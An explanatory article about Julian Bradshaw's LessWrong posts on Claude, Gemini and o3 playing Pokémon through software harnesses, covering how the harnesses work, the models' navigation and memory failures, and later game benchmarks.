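# Julian Bradshaw on what Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon shows about AI agents

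## The posts, the game and the software that lets a model play

Julian Bradshaw is a software developer who writes on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed artificial intelligence and its risks. Between March 2025 and May 2026, Bradshaw published a series of posts there about large language models playing the Game Boy games Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue on public livestreams. Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The models played for weeks or months at a stretch with no human at the controls, and viewers could read the reasoning they wrote before each move. In the posts, Bradshaw considers what these runs show about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a long task without a person directing each step.

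The main posts, in order, with the people who wrote them:

- March 2025: *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, by Bradshaw, with long quotations from a friend who had been watching Claude's stream.
- 19 April 2025: *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, by Bradshaw.
- 21 April 2025: *Research Notes*, by a friend who wished to remain anonymous and who had tried three companies' models on one setup. Bradshaw did some editing.
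- 27 April 2025: *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, a short notice by Bradshaw releasing the friend's code.
- 9 December 2025: *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, mostly a friend's notes, with an introduction and some editing by Bradshaw.
- 16 May 2026: *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, mainly by a friend, with what Bradshaw calls substantial editing.

Bradshaw also posted short updates on the same forum. They reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, that Claude Opus 4 got no further than its predecessor, and that OpenAI's o3 finished Pokémon Red. An update after the last long post reported that Claude Fable had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, in just over 50 hours.

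The central argument of the series started with Bradshaw's unnamed friend, so it is easy to credit the wrong person. In passages that Bradshaw quotes in March 2025, the friend contends that "Executive Function is an unsolved problem" for language models. Executive function here means setting goals, ranking them, holding several at once and noticing when a plan has failed. Bradshaw takes up the argument in the surrounding text and also added one line to the quotation, as a footnote acknowledges. In the May 2026 post, after the opening disclaimer, "I" is the friend and "my friend" is Bradshaw. The December notes mention testing several models on a screen from the start of the game in the days of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fits the experiments in *Research Notes*, so one person probably wrote all three.

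### The game

Pokémon Red and Blue came out in Japan in 1996 and in the rest of the world in 1998. The two versions are almost the same, except that a few of the creatures, called Pokémon, appear in only one of them. The player sees a small character from above and walks it through towns, roads, forests and caves. The story opens in a bedroom, where the player must first find the stairs. Soon afterwards, Professor Oak offers the player one of three Pokémon, and the player catches others in the wild.

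In battles, each side picks a move every turn, and Pokémon that win grow stronger. If the whole team faints, the player wakes up at the last healing station they used, sometimes a long walk from the battle. Eight towns have a gym, and beating its leader earns a badge, so the posts use badges as a rough measure of progress. With all eight badges, the player can cross a final cave and fight the Elite Four, four strong trainers in a row, and then the reigning Champion.

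Bradshaw and the friend both found early on that the models handled battles fairly well but had much more trouble getting from one battle to the next. Viridian Forest and the cave system of Mt. Moon are mazes. In the hideout of Team Rocket, a criminal gang, arrows on the floor send the player sliding across the room. The Safari Zone allows only a set number of steps, and in the last cave, Victory Road, the player must push boulders onto switches.

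Other obstacles depend on doing things in the right order. A small tree blocks the way to one gym, and the captain of a ship, the S.S. Anne, hands over the technique for cutting it down. A player who sees the tree first has to remember it, work out what would remove it, find the ship and come back. No single step is hard, but the player has to keep track of them all over hours of play with plenty of distractions, which makes a children's game a plausible test of an agent.

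Bradshaw uses 26 hours as the human benchmark, which is the average time to finish Red on HowLongToBeat, a website that collects completion times. Several LessWrong commenters doubted that this figure represents an average person.

### Who runs the streams, and why

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee who helps the company's customers build agents, runs Claude's stream, ClaudePlaysPokemon, on the livestreaming site Twitch. He started it as a side project around June 2024, partly inspired by Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 stream in which more than a million people typed commands to steer a single game. In an April 2025 interview for Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, Hershey said the aim was to see how well Claude works over a very long period.

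Most tests of language models pose a question and mark the answer. Dianne Na Penn, who leads research for Anthropic's product team, told The Information that multiple-choice questions cannot show how well a model pursues a goal. Hershey's early trials suggested that the game could at least distinguish between models. Claude 3.0 Sonnet could not get the game going, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed what Hershey called "glimmers of hope". Claude 3.7 Sonnet got further, and Anthropic opened the public stream with that model in February 2025. Anthropic's *Visible extended thinking*, published with the model's release, presented the game as evidence that the new model was better at sustained work.

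Hershey also wanted to test a general model on a task it hadn't been trained for, with as little preparation as possible. A program built for Pokémon would prove little. Bradshaw points out that a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) had already beaten Red that same February. Hershey didn't want to program a route for Claude either, since that would only test whether Claude could follow instructions, which Anthropic already knew it could.

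Claude was untrained only in the sense that it had not practised the game. Its training data included writing about the game, and it could name the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them. In the May 2026 post, the friend writes that every language model has clearly read the walkthroughs, and that this makes Red a less than ideal test of reasoning. But when a model gets stuck on something it can describe correctly if asked, an observer can rule out ignorance as the cause.

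Joel Z, a software engineer with no affiliation to Google, set up Gemini's stream after watching Claude's. On the stream's About page, archived as *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Joel Z explains that Gemini plays Blue because Claude was already playing Red and Blue was the first Pokémon game Joel Z ever played. Joel Z thought the software around Claude had many shortcomings and, unlike Hershey, wanted to see how far Gemini would get with the right tools. Joel Z asks visitors not to treat the result as a benchmark. According to Bradshaw, viewers said that Google had been in touch and may have helped with usage limits, but Bradshaw had no other evidence for this.

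### One action, step by step

A language model takes in text and images and produces only text, so it cannot press a button itself. A layer of software called the harness connects the model to the game. The posts also call it a scaffold or agent harness. The harness runs a loop, and each pass through the loop is one action, or reasoning step.

Engadget describes one such moment, when Claude ran into a wild Zubat, a bat-like Pokémon, on its way to the square at (24,24). The encounter went roughly like this.

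1. The harness takes a still picture of the screen from an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy on an ordinary computer. It also copies facts from the game's memory, such as the player's location, badges, money, items and the health of the team.
2. It draws an overlay on the picture: coordinates and, in Claude's case, colours that show where the player can walk.
3. It sends the picture and the facts to the model, along with the record of recent actions, any saved notes and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions and advice.
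4. The model writes out its reasoning, often several paragraphs of it. Here Claude concluded that it should run from the fight to save its strength.
5. The model ends with a tool call, a short command in a format the harness can carry out, such as a button to press.
6. The harness presses the button, waits for the game to respond and takes a new picture.

The model receives nothing between screenshots. A child whose character walks into a tree hears the bump and sees the character stay where it is, but Claude has to work out from the next screenshot that its last command failed. If it misreads that screenshot, it may carry on as though it had moved.

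The models play slowly. Bradshaw estimated from the stream's counter that Claude took about 10,000 actions in 40 hours, or one every 14 seconds. Action counts are a poor way to compare runs, because some harnesses accept one button press per action and others a whole sequence, and Hershey changed the rules for Claude's stream over time. A lower count can therefore mean better play or just more presses per action.

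Every action also adds text and images that the model has to take into account, up to a limit called the context window. When the window fills up, the harness has the model summarise recent events and replaces the old exchanges with the summary. In mid-2025 Joel Z's harness did this about every 100 actions. The model loses whatever the summary leaves out, unless it saved that information elsewhere. Claude's harness lets it write notes in memory files, which are kept when the old exchanges are deleted. These files are the closest thing Claude has to a long-term memory of its own game, but any false notes in them persist too.

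The remaining parts of a harness are there to make up for particular weaknesses:

- A navigation tool spares the model from steering square by square. Claude can name a square on the screen, and the harness walks the figure there if a path exists.
- A minimap is a text map of the ground explored so far, which the harness builds and hands to the model. Gemini had one and Claude did not. Joel Z defends it on the grounds that people form a map in their heads as they play, while the models of the time could not.
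- A critic is a second copy of the model with instructions to review the player's recent conduct and get it out of loops. Gemini's looked over the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. It drew its suggestions from the model's own training and not from a game guide, so they were often wrong.
- Specialist helpers are further copies of the model with one narrow job each. Joel Z gave Gemini one for planning routes and another for boulder puzzles.

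None of this is obviously cheating, since a model without eyes or hands needs some way to perceive and control the game. But each part does work that a human player does unaided, and some of that work (remembering, finding the way, noticing when it is stuck) is exactly what the game is supposed to test. Bradshaw worried in April 2025 that with too much support "we're hardly even testing the models, just the harnesses". Hershey kept Claude's harness fairly plain for similar reasons. The friend who wrote *Research Notes* started from a basic version of Hershey's code and added to it, partly out of frustration at watching Claude get stuck, and so had to decide repeatedly how much help was fair.

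The vision-only harness, at the far end of the scale, gives the model screenshots but no map, overlay or data from the game's memory. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* examined nine of the better-known open-source harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some of the others were labelled vision-only but copied the player's coordinates from the game's memory every turn. Anthropic's public starter kit openly reads the game's memory and gives the model its money, badges, coordinates and team, as well as the text of on-screen dialogue.

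## What watching the Claude and Gemini streams showed

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first attempts

Anthropic's chart for Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the model winning three badges in about 35,000 actions. Bradshaw found the chart believable, but calculated in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* that this many actions would take about 140 hours at the stream's pace, or nearly a month of full-time work. The human benchmark for the entire game is 26 hours.

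Results on the public stream were similar. The first attempt was basically a trial. In the second, Claude won two badges but needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, which has only a few levels and a few trainers. It walked in loops, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and edged along solid walls looking for exits. It also kept choosing the obvious route, which was a trap, instead of the longer, correct one. The attempt ended at 35,000 actions because Claude never realised that it had to talk to a character called Bill. Instead, it kept circling the same buildings and at times complained that the game might be broken.

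For the third attempt, Claude had a new memory system of short-term and long-term text files that it could edit and archive. The friend Bradshaw quotes thought this improved navigation but exposed a deeper problem. About 25 hours into Mt. Moon, Claude lost a battle and woke up at a healing station outside the cave. It wrongly concluded that it had made it through and deleted all its notes on the route. Better storage could not have prevented this, because the mistake was in judging whether it had reached its goal.

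Bradshaw concludes from failures like these that Claude is good at short-term reasoning, as in battles, but has poor executive function and memory. The friend's clearest example is that Claude could train its team or move forward when either was its current goal, but was bad at doing both at once. It would train a little when its team was healthy, then stop as soon as the team took some damage. The friend guessed that Claude would have got about ten times further with some guidance from a person once an hour.

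Hershey took a kinder view of the same stream. Engadget reports that Hershey thought 3.7 Sonnet was the first model in which "you could squint and see signs of life", and that Anthropic saw it change its approach when a plan failed. The two views differ partly because Hershey was comparing Claude with earlier Claudes, while Bradshaw was comparing it with a child. But they also disagree about what happened, since Bradshaw saw a model that would not try anything new even when every option it was cycling through had failed.

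Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* had predicted that developers would "unhobble" language models, turning brilliant short-term thinkers into capable agents. Bradshaw thought the stream proved that this was still a long way off. Bradshaw still considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, possible within two years, but it seemed to require "some new paradigm".

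One commenter thought that a single algorithmic improvement might be enough, perhaps within a year. Another predicted that a model would finish Red in under three months, and that everyone who had pushed back their AGI forecasts because of the stream would have to undo the change. A third expected a lab to succeed eventually, but only with a harness that tightly guided the model. Gemini's win in Pokémon Blue that May largely fulfilled the last two predictions. It showed that a model could finish the game without a new paradigm, but it didn't settle Bradshaw's forecast, which was about AGI.

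### Would a child do better?

The most detailed objection was to Bradshaw's claim that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. A commenter recalled getting stuck at age eight or nine in the first room of Pokémon Red, where Claude 3.0 Sonnet also got stuck. To leave, the player has to stand on a rug and press down. Other people online remembered the same problem, and the designers of the FireRed remake made the rug stick out a little. Another player mistook the exit of Viridian Forest for a wall and wandered around lost. The commenter argued that people run into trivial obstacles all the time and get past them by asking someone or searching the internet, neither of which Claude could do.

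Bradshaw replied that people do get confused but are much better at getting unstuck, because they try new things and learn from their mistakes, and that a six-year-old who kept at it for as long as Claude did would get much further. The commenter answered, half joking, that a seven-year-old can also cry until a parent helps. Later the commenter conceded that "worse than a 9 year old" would have been hard to dispute, but wanted to separate vision, memory and executive function. The commenter argued that Claude's vision and memory were so bad that its executive function might be at human level and no one could tell.

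The 26-hour benchmark has problems too, because it counts only people who finished the game and then logged their time. Bradshaw granted that this favours keen gamers, but thought them a reasonable comparison for a model that never gives up and has read everything about Pokémon. Another commenter pointed out that the average still leaves out everyone who tried hard and failed. The friend had also wrongly claimed in the post that random button presses could finish the game and had done so. Bradshaw added a correction after commenters explained that this would take an absurd amount of time.

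Nobody in the discussion had data on young children playing without help, so the claim about six-year-olds rests on memory and intuition. Still, most of the childhood stories are about not knowing a convention of the game, such as using a carpet as a door. Claude's 78 hours in Mt. Moon are harder to explain that way, because Claude had plenty of time to notice that its approach was failing.

### Claude against Gemini

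In April 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of the next best model. That model had three badges, he said, "though with a different agent harness". By 19 April, when Bradshaw posted *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini had made it nearly twice as far as Claude, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's roughly 215,000.

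The totals exaggerate the gap somewhat. Claude had made its last real advance at around 118,000 actions, almost three weeks earlier, so nearly half of its total came after it had stopped progressing. Gemini's counter had also missed roughly the first 48 hours of play. Gemini was still clearly ahead, and Bradshaw asked whether the model itself was the reason.

The two harnesses had similar parts, but Gemini's gave it more information as text. Both models read the game's screen badly, and Gemini depended on it much less because its screenshots had more detailed text labels and it also had the minimap. According to Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the map gave each square's type, such as water, a tree Gemini could cut or a floor arrow, and the number of times it had been visited. At one point Joel Z removed the images altogether, and Gemini played about as well without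 them. It was in effect playing a text game, while Claude still had to work out much of its surroundings from images.

Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better navigation tool, but one commenter strongly disagreed. Claude's tool worked only within the visible screen, so Claude itself had to recognize that it needed to go around a wall, not through it. Gemini's helper could plan a route halfway across a map that Gemini had already explored. Gemini might therefore cross a maze in one or two turns, while Claude would take all day and by then have forgotten its goal. *Gemini 2.5* reports routes of up to 50 actions, and 150 in extreme cases, which supports the commenter.

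Joel Z was also changing Gemini's harness during the run. In the Team Rocket hideout, Gemini got so lost that Joel Z told it to stay on one floor and solve the maze there, but it left the floor anyway. On 14 April he gave it the route-planning helper, which it used to solve the maze. Joel Z denied that this was cheating. Gemini got no walkthroughs, and the nearest thing to a specific hint was being told to talk to one gang member twice to get a key, which was necessary because of a bug in the game. Joel Z also pointed out that Hershey had refined Claude's harness before its stream began, whereas viewers of Gemini's stream watched the development live. This is a reasonable defence of the project, but a developer who can see exactly where the model is failing and add a tool for that spot gives it an advantage that Hershey's earlier tuning didn't give Claude.

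Bradshaw concluded that these runs could not show which model was better at Pokémon. Joel Z agreed, and when asked on Reddit why Gemini had done so much better, answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." In May 2026 the friend offered another explanation for Gemini's early lead, that Gemini had memorised where to leave Cerulean City, past a small tree on the east side.

Bradshaw estimated that a proper comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, because luck plays such a large part. Gemini had just failed in the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. Bradshaw expected ten playthroughs to take perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models. That estimate holds up well, since ten runs in a row would take 339 days at the 813 hours Gemini eventually needed for its first win.

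One commenter called the post a straw man, arguing that neither company's announcement had claimed to be a rigorous test, that the streams were obviously for fun, and that getting so far with a fairly light harness was surely a win for the model. The commenter is right that Kilpatrick had mentioned the harness. But Anthropic had used the game to promote Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google was now using it to promote Gemini, so readers had good reason to ask how meaningful the comparison was.

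### The finished runs

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025. Joel Z was still changing the harness near the end. Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road on its own, and he added the boulder helper when it slowed down on the third.

Because the harness had changed so much, a LessWrong reader wondered whether its final version could play the whole game, or whether late additions had broken something that worked earlier. Joel Z restarted the game on 22 May, the day Claude's stream relaunched with Claude 4, and left the harness unchanged. On the archived About page of *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Joel Z invited viewers to compare the two "very different harnesses". Gemini completed this second run in half the time of the first, which showed that the final harness worked for the whole game. But Joel Z had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the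 speedup can't be attributed entirely to the harness.

OpenAI's o3 then finished Pokémon Red with another elaborate harness. Later in 2025, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex game, with a harness that Bradshaw and the friend describe as fairly minimal. The table gives Bradshaw's figures for each run, except that the times for the two Gemini wins are Google's. Bradshaw reported 816 hours for the first Gemini win. The last column is actions divided by hours.

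| Run | Actions | Hours | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red, start of third attempt (unfinished) | about 12,000 | about 48 | 250 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, first win | 106,505 | 813 | 131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, second win | 36,801 | 406.5 | 91 |
| o3, Red | about 18,000 | 388 | 46 |
| GPT-5.1, Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | 88 |

o3 needed half as many actions as Gemini did in its second win, but that doesn't mean it played twice as well, because actions are not a common unit. In hours, o3 was less than 5% faster. Gemini's second win took half the hours of its first but only about a third of the actions. The two measures differ partly because models think for different lengths of time before they act, and partly because harnesses count actions differently. Google's team warns about the counting and prefers to report hours, though a faster model can finish in fewer hours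 without playing any better.

In April, Bradshaw had written that Pokémon results would not be impressive until models stopped needing tens of thousands of mostly wasted steps. GPT-5.1 needed fewer steps than that by either measure, and Bradshaw and the friend estimated that it took only about three times as long as a human player.

### Mistakes that both models made

The streams are better evidence of what the two models had in common. Claude and Gemini came from different companies and ran on different harnesses, so a mistake that both made is unlikely to be a quirk of one setup.

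The oddest example is losing on purpose. According to a commenter on Bradshaw's first post, Claude was right that Route 4 led to Cerulean City, but the route has a stretch on each side of Mt. Moon, and Claude wrongly concluded that it could avoid the cave between them. Whenever it entered the cave by accident and made progress, it let its whole team faint so that the game would send it back outside, where it kept looking for a nonexistent road. Claude got out after about 69 hours, once its critic detected the loop. Google's team also saw Gemini faint deliberately instead of walking out of a difficult place.

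The team traces this kind of behaviour to "context poisoning", in which a false belief gets into the model's goals and summaries and the model keeps reading it back as fact. Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. The tea exists only in the remakes, and in Blue any drink from a vending machine works. For the second run, Joel Z told Gemini to act as though it had never played before, which seems to have prevented some of these errors but may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge. Hershey had likewise told Claude not to trust its instincts about the game.

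Gemini also did badly in mazes where the goal seemed close but could only be reached by a long detour, as Claude had in Mt. Moon. The route-planning helper could solve one of these mazes in a single attempt when it had the whole layout. Gemini therefore seems to have had less trouble working out a path than following it over many separate decisions, which fits the friend's diagnosis of Claude quite well.

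Google's report nevertheless praises Gemini's long-term coherence. In one run, Gemini lost to the second gym leader, then trained two suitable Pokémon for over 24 hours before winning the rematch. This shows persistence, though in pursuit of one goal at a time. Some of the coherence also came from Joel Z's harness, which kept a written list of a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal. Bradshaw saw plenty of "boneheaded decisions" in the run where Gemini beat the game a second time. Gemini needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, and after some of its defeats it spent hours solving Victory Road again when it could have flown straight back.

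### Whose progress is it?

After Gemini's first win, Bradshaw credited the harness's detailed map labels, its separate copies of Gemini for narrow tasks, and a prompt that Joel Z had revised many times. By the end, the prompt included advice such as using the technique for crossing water when a long route has water in the middle. Bradshaw called the result a notable accomplishment but not a "clean" win. Bradshaw attributed most of the difference between Gemini's second win and Claude's three badges to Gemini's more advanced harness. The friend had reached a similar view while building a harness for *Research Notes*.

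Gemini's behaviour after its first win supports this. Joel Z left the stream running, and Gemini wandered back into Mt. Moon and got lost. His prompt told Gemini to explore, so on its first visit the blank areas of the map had led it towards the exit, and it had needed to do less planning itself. When it returned, the map had no blank areas left to guide it.

The model still matters a lot. Google's team compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same harness and found that the choice of model strongly affected performance. Flash often failed to find even fairly simple paths. Joel Z later raced two generations of the model on one harness in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Tests like these can isolate the model's effect, which the separate Claude and Gemini streams could not do.

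A better harness is arguably also progress in its own right. When one LessWrong reader called Joel Z's changes "kind of cheating", another replied that companies deploy AI the same way, with developers noticing where a model fails and adding something to fix it. The second reader also argued that agency built this way would remain specific to each task, and so would not produce AI with dangerous goals of its own. A third reader found that a bizarre leap, since people have general agency and future AI systems could have it too.

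Bradshaw and the friend accepted the practical point in December 2025, arguing that the year's gains in harness design had also improved performance and that raw intelligence was "not necessarily even the most effective" way to improve it at the time. With a good minimap and good prompts, they thought, the best models played Pokémon fairly well. The argument is sound as an account of what AI can do in use, but it is less informative about Bradshaw's original question, which was how a model would cope with a long task for which nobody has yet built the map.

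A later Gemini run came closer to answering it. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Blue without the minimap, the ready-made helpers for routes and boulders, or the data on which squares it could walk on. The friend judged this harness comparable to Claude's, but noted that Gemini could still write Python scripts to find its way. Whether those scripts count as help is debatable, but Gemini had to write them itself instead of getting them from Joel Z.

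## Three models tested on one harness

The two streams ran on different software, but in April 2025 Bradshaw's anonymous friend tested three models on the same software, an extended version of Hershey's starter code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 each played the opening hours of Pokémon Red. The friend's write-up, *Research Notes*, describes an informal project, not a controlled experiment. Besides comparing the models, the friend wanted to coach one of them as far through the game as possible with "fair" help, which meant making up for things the models are not built for, such as long-term memory and good vision, while leaving most of the reasoning and decisions to them.

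The shared harness needed some adapting for Gemini and o3. Claude received the state of the game in its tool results, as about seven separate pieces of text plus a screenshot. Gemini did not consistently notice the screenshot unless the harness joined the text into one long string. o3 often overlooked tool results altogether, so the friend moved the same information into a follow-up message formatted as a user message. Without these changes, the test would partly have measured how well each model handled a format designed for Claude.

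### Adding help one piece at a time

The friend began by watching Claude play on the basic code and added parts wherever it struggled. Claude rarely used the tool for walking to a chosen square, and used it badly, because it could not tell the squares apart. So the friend first added grid coordinates to the screenshot. Claude then aimed better but still used the tool only occasionally, and the friend came to see the tool mostly as a convenience for people watching.

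Permanent labels came next, letting the model attach a note to any square, such as where a door led. The harness then showed the note on the screenshot and in the text. Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, the healing station. But it used the labels only after firm instructions, including one to label every door and staircase it went through, and the friend wondered whether such instructions were still fair. Claude occasionally labelled a random patch of ground as an entrance, which could distract it for hundreds of actions.

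The harness also marked recently visited squares in green, as a substitute for a memory of places. If the model went too long without progress, every square it had ever visited turned blue, as a hint to go somewhere new. Claude mostly ignored the hint. It did better in Viridian Forest once the prompt told it to use the blue squares for a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before backing up to try the next. Claude made a credible attempt, then lost confidence just short of the exit.

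The friend then copied the overlay from Claude's stream, which marks squares the player cannot enter in red and the rest in cyan. This reduced the attempts to walk through tables but did not end them. Claude and Gemini still sometimes called open ground a building and walked up and down looking for its door.

That problem led the friend to add a critic, which reviewed the game whenever the harness summarised the context window. The critic sometimes helped a lot in getting the model out of a loop, but it occasionally repeated a false statement from the conversation. The friend thought it helped overall.

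The one clear failure was mapping. The friend asked the models to draw text maps of their surroundings, and the maps were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates and directions. Replacing the screenshot with exact wall data from the game's memory didn't help.

The version that Bradshaw released on 27 April, in *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, therefore used ordinary code to draw the map and count the moves to each square. It also replaced the colours with words printed on the squares, since the models seemed to do better when information was exactly where they needed it. Writing "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored square helped, though the friend could not explain why. A new helper explored an area without being given the player's goal, which may have been a way round the models' habit of fixing on one wrong route. Bradshaw says in the notice that all this helped "somewhat".

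### What the models struggled with

The bedroom where the game starts was the simplest test of vision. The stairs are at the back right, but all three models usually headed for the bed at the lower left or a plant at the lower right, confidently mistaking one or the other for the stairs. They then typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real stairs. o3 was the only model the friend saw go straight there, on one of several tries. The coloured overlay was on throughout.

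Gemini saw slightly better than Claude and more reliably noticed Pokémon Centers and the red mats that mark exits. Claude could not tell the small tree it had to cut down from the ordinary trees around it. The friend believed this had stopped Claude's stream from progressing, and thought Gemini might have got further only because it could see the tree. A commenter pointed out that Gemini's stream read the positions of these trees from the game's memory and labelled them, so Gemini did not have to see them. But the same commenter had found that Gemini could sometimes identify the right tree in a plain screenshot, and that Claude never could.

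Another reader, who was testing models on FireRed, noticed that the models often began to recognize a feature such as the exit mat once someone mentioned it, even if they weren't told where it was. So the problem may be partly poor vision and partly lacking a cue about what to look for.

The friend was blunter about spatial reasoning, saying that none of the three models could handle a route more complicated than a straight line, even with grid labels and detailed explanations of how coordinates work. The friend suspected that Claude's stream hid much of this weakness because its navigation tool moved the character.

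Memory was less of a problem than the friend had expected. A running history, regular summaries and some notes covered most needs. It was harder to fix the models' inability to tell how long anything had taken, which meant they didn't record the solution to a puzzle that had taken them hours. A commenter had seen the same thing on Claude's stream. Claude filled its notes with wrong ideas while it was stuck, and when it finally did the right thing, the step looked so easy that it wrote down little or nothing. The commenter's explanation was that a model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay frozen while it plays. The model therefore repeats a mistake each time the same situation comes up, where a person would tend to learn from it, and the commenter thought notes did little to override a wrong instinct.

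The friend's most interesting finding is about the models' grasp on reality, which is *Research Notes*' term for the ability to tell what is probably true from what is unlikely or impossible. Without a line of text naming the current town, the models would invent a location and act on it. Even when given the line, they often argued that it must be wrong, until the prompt included a stern statement that it came directly from the game's memory.

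o3 was the worst at letting go of an error. In Professor Oak's laboratory it misjudged the position of the balls that hold the starting Pokémon by a couple of squares, then searched the wrong spot for hundreds of actions although the screen plainly showed nothing there. Its good recall of the conversation made this worse, because the mistake stayed in view. Claude made similar errors but was noticeably better at stopping to reject its own earlier claims.

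All three models also failed to use what they knew. Each knew that the player first meets Oak in the grass north of town, yet each often mistook the assistant in the laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to trigger the scene. The friend concluded that the models could not trust their own knowledge of the game over whatever text was in front of them. To correct this, the released harness instructed the critic to always trust the game's memory, mostly trust knowledge from training, and mostly distrust its own vision.

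### Why the comparison had no winner

Claude's vision kept the friend from ranking it above Gemini, but the friend was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better on the same harness. o3 played some of the best Pokémon the friend had seen, including a nearly perfect opening, but then got stuck in loops it might never have escaped. The friend suggested that wiping o3's context every 1,000 steps might have broken the loops, but only by brute force.

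This is a useful check on the streams, where Gemini's large lead made it look like the stronger player, but it's weak evidence that the models were equal. The friend doesn't report success rates or say how many runs each model had. The tests covered only the early game, the prompts kept changing, and the friend had started by fixing the problems Claude ran into.

The cost figures are inconsistent too. The friend puts 2,000 steps at about $30, which would make 50,000 steps $750, but elsewhere gives $1,500 for 50,000. According to a picture caption, 800 of o3's actions cost around $100, roughly eight times the $30 rate. At any of these rates, the expense explains why the friend ran short tests instead of full games.

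### Playing from screenshots alone

Formal benchmarks have dealt with the harness problem in two main ways. One is to remove nearly all the help. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten games from the 1990s, three of them kept secret so that nobody could build tools for them. The models saw the raw screen and a short description of the controls and objectives. The rules banned overlays, data from the game's memory and human intervention. The harness supplied little more than the last few frames and a scratchpad for notes.

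The software scored each run by comparing the model's screen with images from walkthrough videos and recording the furthest checkpoint the model had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared the top score, 0.48%, by reaching the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land* and none in the other nine games. Models are slow to choose a move, and most of these games keep running in the meantime, so the team also tried a version with three games that paused between moves. The best score on that version was 1.6%, from the same checkpoint in *Kirby*.

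Neither Gemini nor Claude reached the first checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal, one of the ten games, although Gemini had just finished the very similar Pokémon Blue on its stream. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the stream's tools and overlays, and to prompts that changed during the run and sometimes contained direct instructions.

Bradshaw liked this approach. In a reply under *Research Notes*, Bradshaw wrote that advancing quickly and cheaply through Pokémon Red on such a basic harness would be a sign of real progress, and that until then Bradshaw would stay sceptical of AGI arriving within a few years.

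The rules are fairer than the streams' rules, but the scores are too close to zero to rank the models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, came third overall with 0.09%, yet it was the only one to reach a checkpoint in Crystal. Zhang and colleagues could afford only one run per game, though repeated runs of Gemini on three games varied little. Such a bare harness also makes it hard to tell why a model fails, because a model that can't read the screen never gets far enough to show whether it can plan.

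Three simple practice games give a better idea of the cause. A human could finish all three through the models' interface. Claude and Gemini clicked on every target in the first game but could hardly drag an object along a path in the second. In the third, Claude steered a marker through eight of ten small mazes and Gemini through five. The friend had found both models hopeless at any route more complicated than a straight line, so part of that trouble probably came from Pokémon's cluttered screen rather than from route-finding itself.

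The team also saw mistakes like those in Pokémon Red. In a *Zelda* game, every model identified the exit at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing down wherever the character stood. In *Doom II*, GPT-4o overwrote its notes when it entered a new area and went back and forth between places it had already searched.

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) study causes more directly in *lmgame-Bench*. Their harness for six games has separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning, and researchers can switch each one on or off to see what it contributes.

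### Giving every model the same help

The other way is to give every model the same substantial harness, as the friend did, but with fixed rules and measured results. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *The PokeAgent Challenge* because the public runs used different games, harnesses and units of progress. They describe any harness by five features: what it shows the model, which tools it offers, how it stores memories, how it gives feedback, and whether the model has been trained for the task.

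Half of the challenge is competitive battles, and the other half is a race to the first gym badge in Pokémon Emerald, a later game in the series. The route has 15 milestones. The game keeps running while the model thinks. Agents see the screen and basic facts about their team, but the benchmark does not reveal puzzle states, moving obstacles or items.

Karten and colleagues ran five leading models on their own harness. It had a route-finder, a store of discoveries, and helpers for battles, for puzzles and for checking whether a goal was complete. They also held a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, where six of 22 teams finished the route. The table combines the main results with human times.

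| Player | Time to first badge (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Heatz, first place: scripts by a language model, refined by reinforcement learning | 0:40 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second place: reinforcement learning only | 1:15 |
| Average human | 1:22 |
| Anthonys, third place: language model with a harness | 1:29 |
| Deepest, fifth place: Gemini 2.5 Flash with a harness | 2:04 |
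| Gemini 3 Flash on the organisers' harness | about 2:24 on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Gemini 3 Flash finished in less than half the time of Claude's fastest run on the same harness, so the model clearly matters. But Claude's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, which supports Bradshaw's earlier point that a single playthrough is weak evidence. The running clock also favours quick models. Gemini 3 Flash took less time than the larger Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions.

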